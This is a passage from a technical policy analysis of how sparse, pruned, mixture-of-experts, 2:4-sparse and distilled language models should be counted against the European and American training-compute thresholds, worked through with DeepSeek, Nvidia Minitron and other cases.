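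"Drawing Early-Bird Tickets" (You et al.) restarts the full training schedule after pruning. Under that schedule, the sparse network would train on all 10 trillion tokens, and the count would be 9 × 10^24 operations.

The result depends heavily on when the developer prunes:

| Share of tokens before pruning to 20% density | Active-parameter count |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 8.4 × 10^24 |
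| 16.7% | 10^25 |
| 20% | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| 25% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.8 × 10^25 |

A developer using the mask-distance test doesn't know in advance when it will prune. It might estimate 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP before the run but finish at 1.08 × 10^25 because the masks took longer than expected to settle. It would then have to notify the Commission.

The Commission's 30% margin covers an error of this size, since a reported 8.4 × 10^24 allows for a true total between 5.9 × 10^24 and 1.09 × 10^25. The executed count is far outside that range, at more than three and a half times the reported figure.

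Pruning parameters doesn't reduce the compute used for attention. If the six-per-parameter formula misses about 6% of the dense reference run, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, the developer has to add about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which raises the pruned run from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission's shortcut ignores attention, but it is only for dense models. So this run could exceed the threshold even if the developer leaves out every operation on a zero.

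### Masks chosen before training

Pruning at initialisation removes parameters while they still have their random starting values. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared three methods that give each parameter a score and remove the lowest- or highest-scoring ones:

- SNIP takes a sample of training data and multiplies each parameter by its gradient, which measures how much a small change to the parameter would change the loss. It removes the parameters for which this product is closest to zero.
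- GraSP estimates how removing each parameter would affect the gradients in the rest of the network. It removes the parameters that do most to weaken them, or least to strengthen them.
- SynFlow uses no data. It makes every parameter positive, feeds in an input of all ones and scores each parameter by its contribution to the output. It prunes over 100 rounds, rescoring each time, so that it doesn't cut off an entire layer.

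SNIP can keep different parameters than pruning by size would. A parameter of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 scores 2, while a parameter of −4 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.4, so SNIP would keep the first even though pruning by size would keep the second. At high sparsity SNIP sometimes removes every parameter in a layer, which makes the network untrainable, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021).

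These methods take almost no compute to run. If the developer of the reference run scored its parameters on 10 million tokens, the search would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, a millionth of the dense total. The active-parameter count would then be 6 × 10^24 operations, the same as if finding the mask had taken no compute.

The masks, however, preserve accuracy less well than pruning after training. Frankle and colleagues compared the early methods with removing the smallest weights after training on four image classifiers. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow matched the full network's accuracy up to 59% sparsity, while pruning after training matched it up to 93.1%. On ResNet-18, the best early method matched it up to 89.3% sparsity, and pruning after training up to 96.5%. On ResNet-50, the largest test, none of the early methods matched the full network at any sparsity where random pruning failed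 to.

Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask at random within each layer, keeping the number of surviving parameters per layer the same. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had therefore found useful proportions of parameters to keep in each layer, but their choice of individual parameters did not improve accuracy. Drawing new starting values did not reduce accuracy either. Both changes do reduce accuracy for masks made after training, so those masks contain information about particular parameters.

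The main reason to count a dense search is that something from it carries over to the final model. A mask chosen at initialisation carries over nothing from training, because no training has happened yet. Choosing it is more like an ordinary design decision, such as how many layers to use, so the developer can argue with some force that the sparse network is the architecture. The dense-equivalent count is also at its weakest here, because it measures the training of a network that the developer never trained. Neither point changes which operations the chips execute.

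Accuracy improved when Frankle and colleagues applied the scoring methods later in training, but it matched the full network's only when they pruned nearly halfway through, if at all. They also repeated the whole training schedule after pruning. A reference run that trained densely for half its tokens and then trained the sparse network on all 10 trillion would use 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

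That seems inconsistent with the early-bird results, where pruning an eighth of the way through training was enough. But the early-bird study removed whole channels, while the other study removed single parameters. You and colleagues also lost accuracy in the early-bird study when they moved from small photographs to ImageNet and pruned 30% or more.

### Masks that change during training

In dynamic sparse training, the network is sparse from the first step, but the developer keeps changing which parameters are active. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale et al., 2019) introduced the best-known version, RigL, which starts with a random mask. Every 100 steps or so, it drops some of the smallest active parameters and activates the same number of inactive ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. The new parameters start at zero.

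To find the largest gradients among inactive parameters, the chips have to calculate a gradient for every parameter in the unpruned network, including those at zero. RigL does this only at the update steps. Evci and colleagues give the average number of operations per training example as

(3 × f_S × ΔT + 2 × f_S + f_D) ÷ (ΔT + 1),

where f_S is the cost of a forward pass through the sparse network, f_D the cost through the dense one, and ΔT the number of ordinary steps between updates. An ordinary step costs 3 × f_S, and at an update step one of those three parts runs at the dense cost.

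At 20% density f_S is 0.2 × f_D, and with ΔT = 100 the formula gives 0.608 × f_D per step. A dense step takes 3 × f_D, so RigL uses 20.3% of the dense compute. For the reference run that is 6.08 × 10^24 operations, about 1.3% more than the 6 × 10^24 for a mask that never changes, because RigL periodically computes a dense gradient.

Another method, Sparse Networks from Scratch, needs the dense gradient at *every* step. Its compute per example is 2 × f_S + f_D, which at the same density is 47% of the compute for dense training, so the reference run would come to 1.4 × 10^25 operations. A strict active-parameter count would give only 6 × 10^24, because it would leave out the 8 × 10^24 operations that compute gradients for inactive parameters. But the method uses those gradients to decide which parameters to activate next, so the argument that operations on zeros contribute nothing fails here.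 An active-parameter rule would need an exception for gradients that the developer uses to update the mask.

All of these savings are calculated assuming that software skips every zero. With ordinary masked routines, chips compute the full gradient at every step, although RigL uses it only occasionally. Evci and colleagues list training extremely large sparse models as a possible use of RigL, but one that nobody had explored because suitable hardware and software were lacking.

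Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much the method matters at a fixed 80% sparsity. "Small dense" is a dense network with about as many parameters as the sparse ones:

| Training method | Calculated training operations, dense = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.00 | 76.8% |
| Sparse, fixed random mask | 0.23 | 70.6% |
| Sparse, SNIP mask | 0.23 | 72.0% |
| Small dense | 0.20 | 72.1% |
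| Sparse, RigL | 0.23 | 74.6% |
| Small dense, trained five times as long | 1.01 | 73.9% |
| Sparse, RigL, trained five times as long | 1.14 | 76.6% |

RigL almost matched the dense network, but only after training for five times as many steps, which cancelled the saving. If the reference run needed the same extension, counting only active parameters would again give 3 × 10^25 operations. Ordinary chips would execute 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which also exceeds the American thresholds.

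RigL compares better at 90% sparsity, where the extended run reached 75.7% accuracy with about half the operations of dense training. The 2021 Reproducibility Report on *Rigging the Lottery* also found that on small photographs at this sparsity, training RigL for twice as long beat iterative pruning with similar theoretical compute. When Evci and colleagues trained a small network to predict text one character at a time, RigL did worse than gradual pruning.

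An image classifier's operation count depends on which parameters are removed as well as how many, because it uses some parameters many times per image and others only a few. The sparse networks in the table have the same density in nearly every layer. When Evci and colleagues distributed the same number of zeros differently across the layers, RigL's operation count rose from 0.23 to 0.42 of the dense network's, and its accuracy rose to 75.1%. The main layers of a language model use each active parameter once per token, so the six-per-parameter formula is safer there.

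### Sparse pre-training of language models

Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, tried the simplest approach on language models. They removed parameters at random before training, left the same ones out throughout pre-training, and then restored them for fine-tuning so that all of the parameters could learn. Their larger model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens. The team worked at Cerebras and used its chips, which can skip individual zeros.

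At 75% sparsity, the calculated total was about 40% of the dense model's operations, a reduction of 2.5 times instead of four, because the mask didn't touch attention and the vocabulary layers. These took about a fifth of the dense model's arithmetic. In the smaller model, with 125 million parameters, they took about 40%, and the reduction was only 1.65 times. A developer who multiplied the dense count by the density would therefore have reported far too little for either model. The error should shrink as models grow, but the reference run's 6% is enough to matter close to a threshold.

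The 2.5-fold figure is a count of operations. Thangarasa and colleagues describe a measured speed-up for a single matrix multiplication, of the size found in one layer of GPT-3, but this doesn't show how much time the whole training run saved.

How well the sparse models performed depended on the task. On three tasks that involved turning structured data into sentences, the larger model lost less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human-written text. On summarising financial articles, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.28 to 11.03. The smaller model's perplexity rose by more, from 13.38 to 17.14. This fits the paper's hypothesis that larger models tolerate sparsity better, although two model sizes are not much evidence for a trend.

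The dense fine-tuning makes this method awkward for regulators. Suppose the developer of the reference run pre-trained at 20% density and then fine-tuned all 500 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The fine-tuning would add only 3 × 10^22 operations, so the active-parameter count would stay at about 6 × 10^24. But the finished model would contain no mask and few or no zeros. Applying the standard formula to its size and training data would give 3 × 10^25, so the developer would need records from the run to justify its lower figure.

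### Which count predicts capability

Compute thresholds are meant to track capability, so a counting rule is best judged by whether its total matches the compute needed to train a dense model to the same loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023), Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues trained 160 image and language models at up to 87.5% sparsity. They pruned gradually, from one quarter to three quarters of the way through training. Among models with the same number of surviving parameters, sparser ones had lower loss, though the gains faded quickly. The final parameter count therefore understates what such a model can do. The sparser models also started out larger, since a model that keeps a quarter of its parameters must begin with four times as many.

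They define training cost in two ways, which correspond to two of the disputed counts. The first is the cost of training the original dense network for the same number of steps. The second is the cost if the hardware skipped every zero as soon as it appeared. For a reference run on their pruning schedule with 20% final density, the first is 3 × 10^25 and the second is half that, 1.5 × 10^25. They don't determine which is the better predictor, and they consider it unclear whether sparse models could beat dense ones in a fair comparison.

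Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, offer a simpler law. They take a standard scaling law for dense models and replace the number of parameters with the average number active during training:

L = A ÷ N̄^α + B ÷ D^β + E.

Here L is the final loss, N̄ the average number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset became.

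The reasoning behind the average is that each short stretch of training lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the compute it uses. That compute is proportional to the number of active parameters at the time. The total improvement therefore depends on the sum of the active parameters over the run, or equivalently their average. This only works if a given amount of compute lowers the loss by about the same amount at different points in the run. Jin and colleagues found that it did after roughly the first hundred rounds of pruning.

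They tested the idea directly by training four pairs of models, each with one sparse and one dense model. The two models in each pair had the same average number of active parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, and reached similar losses. Across 30 training configurations, the law's predictions were off by 0.016 on average. They were least accurate at 60% sparsity, where they were off by 0.03.

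If the law held for the reference run, the active-parameter count would be the right predictor. The version pruned after 10% of its tokens has an average of 140 billion active parameters. A dense model with 140 billion parameters trained on the same tokens takes

6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

exactly the active-parameter count. The executed count would say little about capability. Jin and colleagues masked the pruned parameters instead of skipping them, so at 80% final sparsity their chips did about two and a half times the arithmetic that they report. The extra operations didn't improve the models.

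But that run is probably worse than the law predicts. Jin and colleagues got their best results by using the first 25% of the compute for dense training and the next 50% for gradual pruning. Dense steps use more compute than sparse ones, so at 80% final sparsity the dense stage covers only about the first tenth of the tokens, and pruning ends about halfway through them. The reference run instead does all its pruning at once, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing too many parameters in one step damaged the final model.

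A developer who followed one of the tested schedules would have to accept a higher count:

| Reference run, 20% final density | Average active parameters | Active-parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Masked throughout | 100 billion | 6 × 10^24 |
| Pruned in one step after 10% of tokens | 140 billion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Jin and colleagues' schedule | about 200 billion | about 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Frantar and colleagues' schedule | 250 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 |
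| Never pruned | 500 billion | 3 × 10^25 |

Under both tested schedules, the run exceeds the European threshold even when operations on zeros are not counted. A rule that counts only active parameters would therefore cover the versions most likely to work and exempt those with the least evidence behind them.

Other methods don't fit the law as neatly, and no single conversion from active operations to capability could be right for all of them. In the ResNet-50 results, RigL outperformed a small dense network that had used over four times as many operations, so its active-parameter count understates its ability. The same count overstates the ability of the fixed random mask, which did worse than a small dense network that had used slightly fewer operations. Wu and colleagues' results suggest an even larger understatement for models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of data.

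Jin and colleagues' work is the most relevant to the pre-training of large language models, and it supports the active-parameter count as a predictor. But the largest run they report took 4.5 × 10^20 operations, about a twenty-thousandth of the European threshold, so a regulator relying on it would be extrapolating a long way. Their models mostly had fewer than 500 million parameters, with one check above a billion.

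Sparse training can also take more compute than dense training to reach the same ability. OpenAI researchers trained language models with most weights held at zero to make them easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the parts of a sparse model needed for a simple task were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with comparable loss. Training this way reportedly takes far more compute than training an equally capable dense model. If so, counting every executed operation would overstate what these models can do, and could discourage a technique that helps people inspect them.

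The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still works at a small scale. It uses one of OpenAI's sparse models for writing code and compares the results with those from models such as Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters. Wu and colleagues' models were larger but far from the frontier.

Leading developers know these techniques, since Google DeepMind researchers took part in both scaling studies. It is unclear whether any of them trains its flagship models this way, and neither the European nor the American rules would necessarily require a developer to disclose it.

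## Mixture-of-experts models and 2:4 sparse hardware

Mixture-of-experts models and 2:4 sparsity are both in commercial use, and with both, chips can skip the unused arithmetic, so the compute count is less open to dispute than with an ordinary mask. A developer can still get the total badly wrong by using the wrong parameter figure for a mixture-of-experts model or the wrong peak speed for a chip that supports 2:4 sparsity.

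### How a router chooses experts

The Chinese company DeepSeek published nearly everything an outsider needs to count the training compute of its model DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

Most of its layers contain 257 small feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of one large one. One expert processes every token. A router picks eight of the other 256:

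1. It compares the token's numerical representation with a vector belonging to each expert, and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a bias to each score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few.
3. It sends the token to the eight experts with the highest results.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the original scores, together with the output of the expert that processes every token.

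The software never sends that token to the other 248 experts, so they perform no computation for it. This involves no mask and no multiplication by zero.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks the model down by layer, which makes the figure of 37 billion easy to check. By its figures, each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the nine experts that a token uses have 396 million. The layer's attention and router add 189 million, and 58 such layers total 34 billion. Three ordinary layers and the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back bring the total to about 37.5 billion.

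### Counting DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active-parameter count is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters gives a dense-equivalent count of 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. A developer who wrongly applied the Commission's shortcut for dense models would get the second figure.

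The higher count, 6 × 10^25 operations, is more than DeepSeek's chips could have executed during pre-training. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with export rules. Each chip would have needed to perform 6,200 trillion operations a second, more than six times its peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed, but the chips would still have had to run at three times their 8-bit peak. The lower count requires 343 trillion operations a second, or 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give.

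DeepSeek's engineers later published a more detailed count in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They put training compute at 250 billion operations per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, or 3.7 × 10^24 operations in total. The simple formula gives 222 billion per token, and attention probably accounts for most of the difference. Multiplying their reported speed of 385 trillion operations per second per chip by the chip hours also gives 3.7 × 10^24.

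The speed of 385 trillion operations a second per chip can't confirm the count of 250 billion operations per token, because the engineers evidently calculated the speed from that count. The cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which at 250 billion operations per token comes to exactly that speed. Only the chip hours and the peak speed are independent evidence, and they show that the lower count is plausible but don't determine it precisely. A general cost model in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) is a looser check, and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

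Even here there is a small dispute over whether to count masked arithmetic. A language model predicts each token from earlier ones only, so attention masks nearly half of all token pairs. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 385 trillion operations per second without the masked half and 432 trillion with it. Using the higher speed would raise the declared total by 12%, to 4.1 × 10^24, with no change to the training. An error of that size is within the Commission's 30% margin.

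The European total also includes later stages. Training V3 to handle longer passages and then post-training it took another 124,000 chip-hours, less than 5% of the pre-training figure, so the model stays far below 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Models from 2026

A newer DeepSeek model comes much closer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, and gives their parameters and training tokens. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the same figures for an American model. The six-per-parameter formula produces these totals:

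| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens | Active-parameter count | Dense-equivalent count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion / 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion / 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

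V4-Pro's training compute is 3% below the European threshold when counted by active parameters, and more than three times the American threshold when counted as if the model were dense. Its true cumulative total is probably above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, because the formula leaves out attention and everything after pre-training, and only 3 × 10^23 more operations would put the model over. Either the later stages or the gap between the formula and the detailed count would add enough if it were as large a share as in V3.

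Both shares may be different for V4. V4 compresses the attention calculation, but it also handles passages of up to a million tokens, and attention takes more compute per token as passages grow. Its post-training is also more elaborate. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. DeepSeek could argue that the Commission's exemption for distillation excludes much of the specialists' training from the count.

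The 30% margin wouldn't protect a developer who declared 9.7 × 10^24 here, because this estimate leaves out work the developer knows about. Outsiders can't determine the total training compute from the model card that DeepSeek (2026) published for V4, which lists the total and active parameters but not the number of training tokens or the training compute.

The number of active parameters can be ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists it as "8B/16B". To count the training compute of such a model, a regulator would have to ask how many training tokens the model processed with each number of active parameters.

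### What a dense-equivalent count gets wrong

The dense-equivalent count matches the arithmetic that chips perform when they train a masked model with ordinary routines, but it overstates the arithmetic for a mixture-of-experts model. V3's router spreads tokens evenly, so each of its 256 selectable experts learned from about one token in 32, or some 460 billion tokens. The dense-equivalent count treats every expert as if it had learned from all 14.8 trillion.

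The dense-equivalent count can also rise with almost no increase in arithmetic. If DeepSeek had given each expert layer 512 selectable experts and still sent each token to eight, the model would have had 1.3 trillion parameters and a dense-equivalent count of 1.2 × 10^26, enough to exceed the American thresholds. The arithmetic per token would have been the same apart from a slightly larger router. Similarly, Trinity Large has a higher dense-equivalent count than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, although its pre-training took less than 4% as much arithmetic.

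The wording of the laws also supports counting active parameters. When software skips unused experts, this count nearly equals the number of operations executed, so a developer who reports it isn't leaving out operations that its chips performed. The match is especially close for V3 because DeepSeek never dropped tokens from overloaded experts. In a system that did, the active-parameter count would slightly overstate the operations performed.

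There is still an argument for the higher figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the usual view that the compute a model needs depends on its active parameters, while the knowledge it can store depends on its total parameters. As an example, it describes Mixtral 8x7B, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 47 billion, as matching the quality of a dense model with 70 billion.

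DeepSeek-V3 also suggests that counting only active parameters understates a model's ability. DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed other open models, and Llama 3.1 405B was among the leading ones at the time. Zhao and colleagues put Llama's training at 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times V3's. Llama's training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in total. If a dense model needs that much compute to match V3, then the operation count based on V3's active parameters understates its ability by more than a factor of ten, and the dense-equivalent count of 6 × 10^25 is closer.

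But V3 and Llama came from different companies, which trained them on different data with different methods, so some of V3's advantage may have nothing to do with sparsity. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's with at most a third as many active parameters, and its developers partly credit better data. A regulator has good reason to ask for total parameters as evidence of capability. But multiplying total parameters by training tokens overstates the number of operations the chips performed, and the result doesn't reliably measure capability.

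### Two weights in every four

In a 2:4 matrix, at most two of every four neighbouring weights may be non-zero. The first four weights of the toy layer are 3, −1, 0.5 and 2. Keeping the two largest leaves 3, 0, 0 and 2. The chip stores the 3 and the 2 together with their positions, picks out the two matching inputs and does two multiplications instead of four.

The fixed 2:4 pattern makes this fast because every group has the same amount of work. When zeros are scattered at random, some groups have more work than others, and the chip also has to locate the surviving weights. *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that AMD and Meta, like Nvidia, have adopted the pattern for their chips.

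The doubled peak speed that chip makers quote for sparse work is a dense-equivalent speed, because it counts the half of the operations that the chip skips. For 16-bit numbers on the H100, it is about 1,980 trillion operations a second, compared with a dense peak of 989 trillion. The higher figure helps a buyer estimate how long a layer of a given size will take.

### What 2:4 saves in training

Setting half the weights to zero doesn't automatically halve the training compute. Training involves three matrix multiplications for each weight matrix. Two of them, the forward pass and the one that carries the error back, use the weights. The third computes the weight gradients by multiplying the layer's inputs by the errors, so zeros among the weights don't reduce its compute.

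The backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, and Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only along the dimension they sum over. A matrix that follows the 2:4 pattern along its rows usually doesn't follow it down its columns, so the developer may have to prune it again for the backward pass.

For the reference run, with 2:4 weights in every matrix and attention ignored, the executed count depends on which multiplications skip zeros:

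| Multiplications that skip zeros | Operations per parameter per token | Executed count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Forward | 5 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Forward and error | 4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| All | 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The active-parameter rule that Erben and colleagues propose gives 1.5 × 10^25 in every row, although 2:4 weights alone can't bring the executed count below 2 × 10^25. The reference run exceeds the European threshold by either count. With 2:4 sparsity, the rule can change whether a run exceeds the threshold only if the run's dense total is between one and two times the threshold.

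To speed up the remaining multiplication, developers need zeros among the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta used an activation function that sets more than 90% of the values inside a feed-forward layer to zero. Such a layer has two weight matrices and therefore six multiplications. The researchers applied 2:4 to the weights in two of these, and a stricter pattern called Venom to the activations in the other four.

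They also measured what each kind of sparsity costs in quality, by training a model with a billion parameters entirely in sparse steps:

| What is sparse | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.758 |
| One weight matrix, forward only | 2.784 or 2.785 |
| One weight matrix, also when turned on its side | 2.798 or 2.799 |
| Both weight matrices | 2.844 |
| Activations, 2:4 | 2.755 |
| Activations, Venom | 2.789 |

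So 2:4 activations did no measurable harm, while 2:4 weights did some. Madhyastha and colleagues reversed that harm by mixing sparse and dense training steps. With 30,000 of each, the billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.755 and matched the dense model's average score on six benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of dense steps, with 38,000 dense and 10,000 sparse.

A single 2:4 multiplication ran 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as a dense one, less than the theoretical twofold speed-up. Madhyastha and colleagues estimate that using 2:4 for all six multiplications would make a model of Llama 405B's size train only 1.2 times as fast overall, because attention doesn't benefit. With Venom included, they estimate a speed-up of about 1.35 times for the smaller model and 1.39 times for the larger.

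These figures are estimated from timings of individual multiplications, and the last one is doubtful. If the dense 7-billion-parameter model also trained for 48,000 steps, the 38,000 dense steps in the mixed run would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time. In a reference run with the same mix of dense and sparse steps, halving all the arithmetic in the sparse steps would lower the compute count only from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

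*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) keeps the weights dense and uses only zeros in the activations to speed up four of the six multiplications. The first thousand steps are dense because only about half of the activations are zero at the start. All of this model's parameters are active, so an active-parameter count for the reference run would stay at 3 × 10^25 operations. If feed-forward layers made up half the arithmetic, the chips would execute about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the active-parameter count would, unusually, be higher than the work done.

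Some models gain no speed from 2:4 sparsity. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) tested a 2:4 version of an image model, which ran at 0.8 times the dense speed on an A100 and half the dense speed on an H100. Its layers may be too small for the sparse routines. *SpenseGPT* likewise found that a 32-billion-parameter language model on a newer Nvidia chip approached a twofold speed-up only when it processed many tokens at once. With few tokens, the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one. Both tests ran finished models rather than training them, but they show that a 2:4 pattern in the weights does not prove that a developer used the sparse routines.

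The technique also competes with lower numerical precision. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) found that, for running language models, moving to a lower precision is faster and more accurate than adding 2:4 if the hardware supports it. At the lowest supported precision, 2:4 still made the main layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, but the model needed retraining, which restored its text prediction long before its reasoning. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, sparsity at the lowest precision requires a different pattern, which keeps four of every eight weights, in pairs. This pattern reduced accuracy more, and Qin's retraining didn't recover the loss.

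If the same holds for training, developers have little technical reason to choose 2:4 sparsity first. A counting rule could give them a legal reason, because skipping half the operations lowers the total, while switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations does not, since the Commission counts both the same.

### The wrong peak speed

Mixing up the sparse and dense peak speeds can distort the count even for a run that uses no sparsity. Suppose a developer trains a dense model on 9,000 H100s for 60 days, at 40% of the dense peak. Sixty days are 5.184 × 10^6 seconds, so the hardware formula gives

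9,000 × (5.184 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer must notify the Commission. If its monitoring software uses the chip's advertised sparse figure as the peak speed, it will show 20% utilisation, although the chips still perform 396 trillion operations a second. If the person preparing the notification then multiplies that 20% by the dense peak, the total comes to 9.2 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The opposite error, multiplying 40% utilisation by the sparse peak, gives 3.7 × 10^25.

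Either peak gives the right answer for this run if the developer also uses it to calculate utilisation. The Commission's example uses the H100's dense peak of 989 trillion floating-point operations per second, so a developer who follows it needs a utilisation rate measured against that figure.

Numerical precision can cause the same error. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit numbers but calculated its utilisation, 38.94%, against the 16-bit peak. Anyone who combined that percentage with the 8-bit peak would get 7.4 × 10^24 operations instead of 3.7 × 10^24. Zhao and colleagues also published the training speed, 385 trillion operations per second per GPU. Dividing that speed by 38.94% gives 989 trillion, which is the 16-bit peak, so readers can check which peak they used.

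American export controls already have a rule for this. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote entry 3A090, which covers advanced chips, in the Federal Register document *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls depend on a chip's "total processing performance", which exporters calculate from its peak speed. Under the entry's technical notes, exporters must use the dense value for a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still refers licence applicants to those notes. The department's abandoned reporting rule for AI developers took the same approach to computing clusters.

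The export rule is a good model for the hardware formula because it specifies in one line which of two advertised speeds to use. But it covers only the peak speed, so a developer could still lower its compute total by calculating utilisation from active parameters alone.

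## Smaller models cut from a trained larger one

A developer can also finish training a large model and then cut a smaller one out of it. The smaller model needs no mask, so the chips don't multiply by zeros. But it starts with weights that its parent, the larger model, learned over trillions of tokens. The dispute is over whether to count the parent's training in the smaller model's compute total. For one of Nvidia's models, counting it makes the total about 160 times larger.

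### How a developer cuts down a finished model

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, describe the recipe behind Nvidia's Minitron models:

1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the finished model and record the activations.
2. Score the model's parts by the size of their activations. The parts are attention heads (units that each relate tokens to one another in a different way), neurons in the feed-forward layers, and channels, the individual numbers that represent a token.
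3. Delete the lowest-scoring parts. Each matrix loses whole rows or columns and becomes a smaller dense matrix.
4. Retrain the smaller model with the parent as its teacher.

Without its mask, the toy layer returns −3.5 and 5.9 for the inputs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. The first output is closer to zero, so the developer would delete the first row. That would leave five parameters and reduce the forward pass from 20 FLOP to 10.

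A developer can also remove whole layers, after testing how much worse the model predicts without them. Making the model narrower usually works better than making it shallower. After a short retraining, a narrower model with 7.7 billion parameters had a lower loss (2.049) than a shallower one with 9.4 billion (2.155).

The retraining is a form of distillation that reduces the gap between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities:

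loss = sum over tokens of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher ÷ p_student).

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is then about 0.085, and it would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. The teacher also has to run a forward pass on every token.

### Quality compared with training from scratch

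Muralidharan and colleagues compared several ways to make a model with about 4 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
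| Pruned from the 15B parent | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from the 15B parent | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

The paper treats every row except the 400-billion-token one as using equal compute. But by the usual formulas, distilling from the 15B parent took about 1.5 times as much compute as training from scratch on 150 billion tokens, because of the teacher's forward passes. The conclusion still holds, because the model trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens used more compute than any of the others and scored barely above chance on MMLU.

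The inherited weights account for most of the gain on HellaSwag and the teacher's outputs for most of the gain on MMLU, and both gains depended on the parent's training.

Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU after retraining on 94 billion tokens. Its 15B parent scored 66.6, and Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier Nvidia model trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7. The table's comparison with Nemotron-3 doesn't isolate the effect of pruning and retraining, because the parent also belongs to a newer generation of models.

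Nvidia then tried the method on other companies' models. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Mistral NeMo from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and retrained it on 380 billion tokens. The smaller model scored 69.5 on MMLU, compared with 69.0 for the original and 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens.

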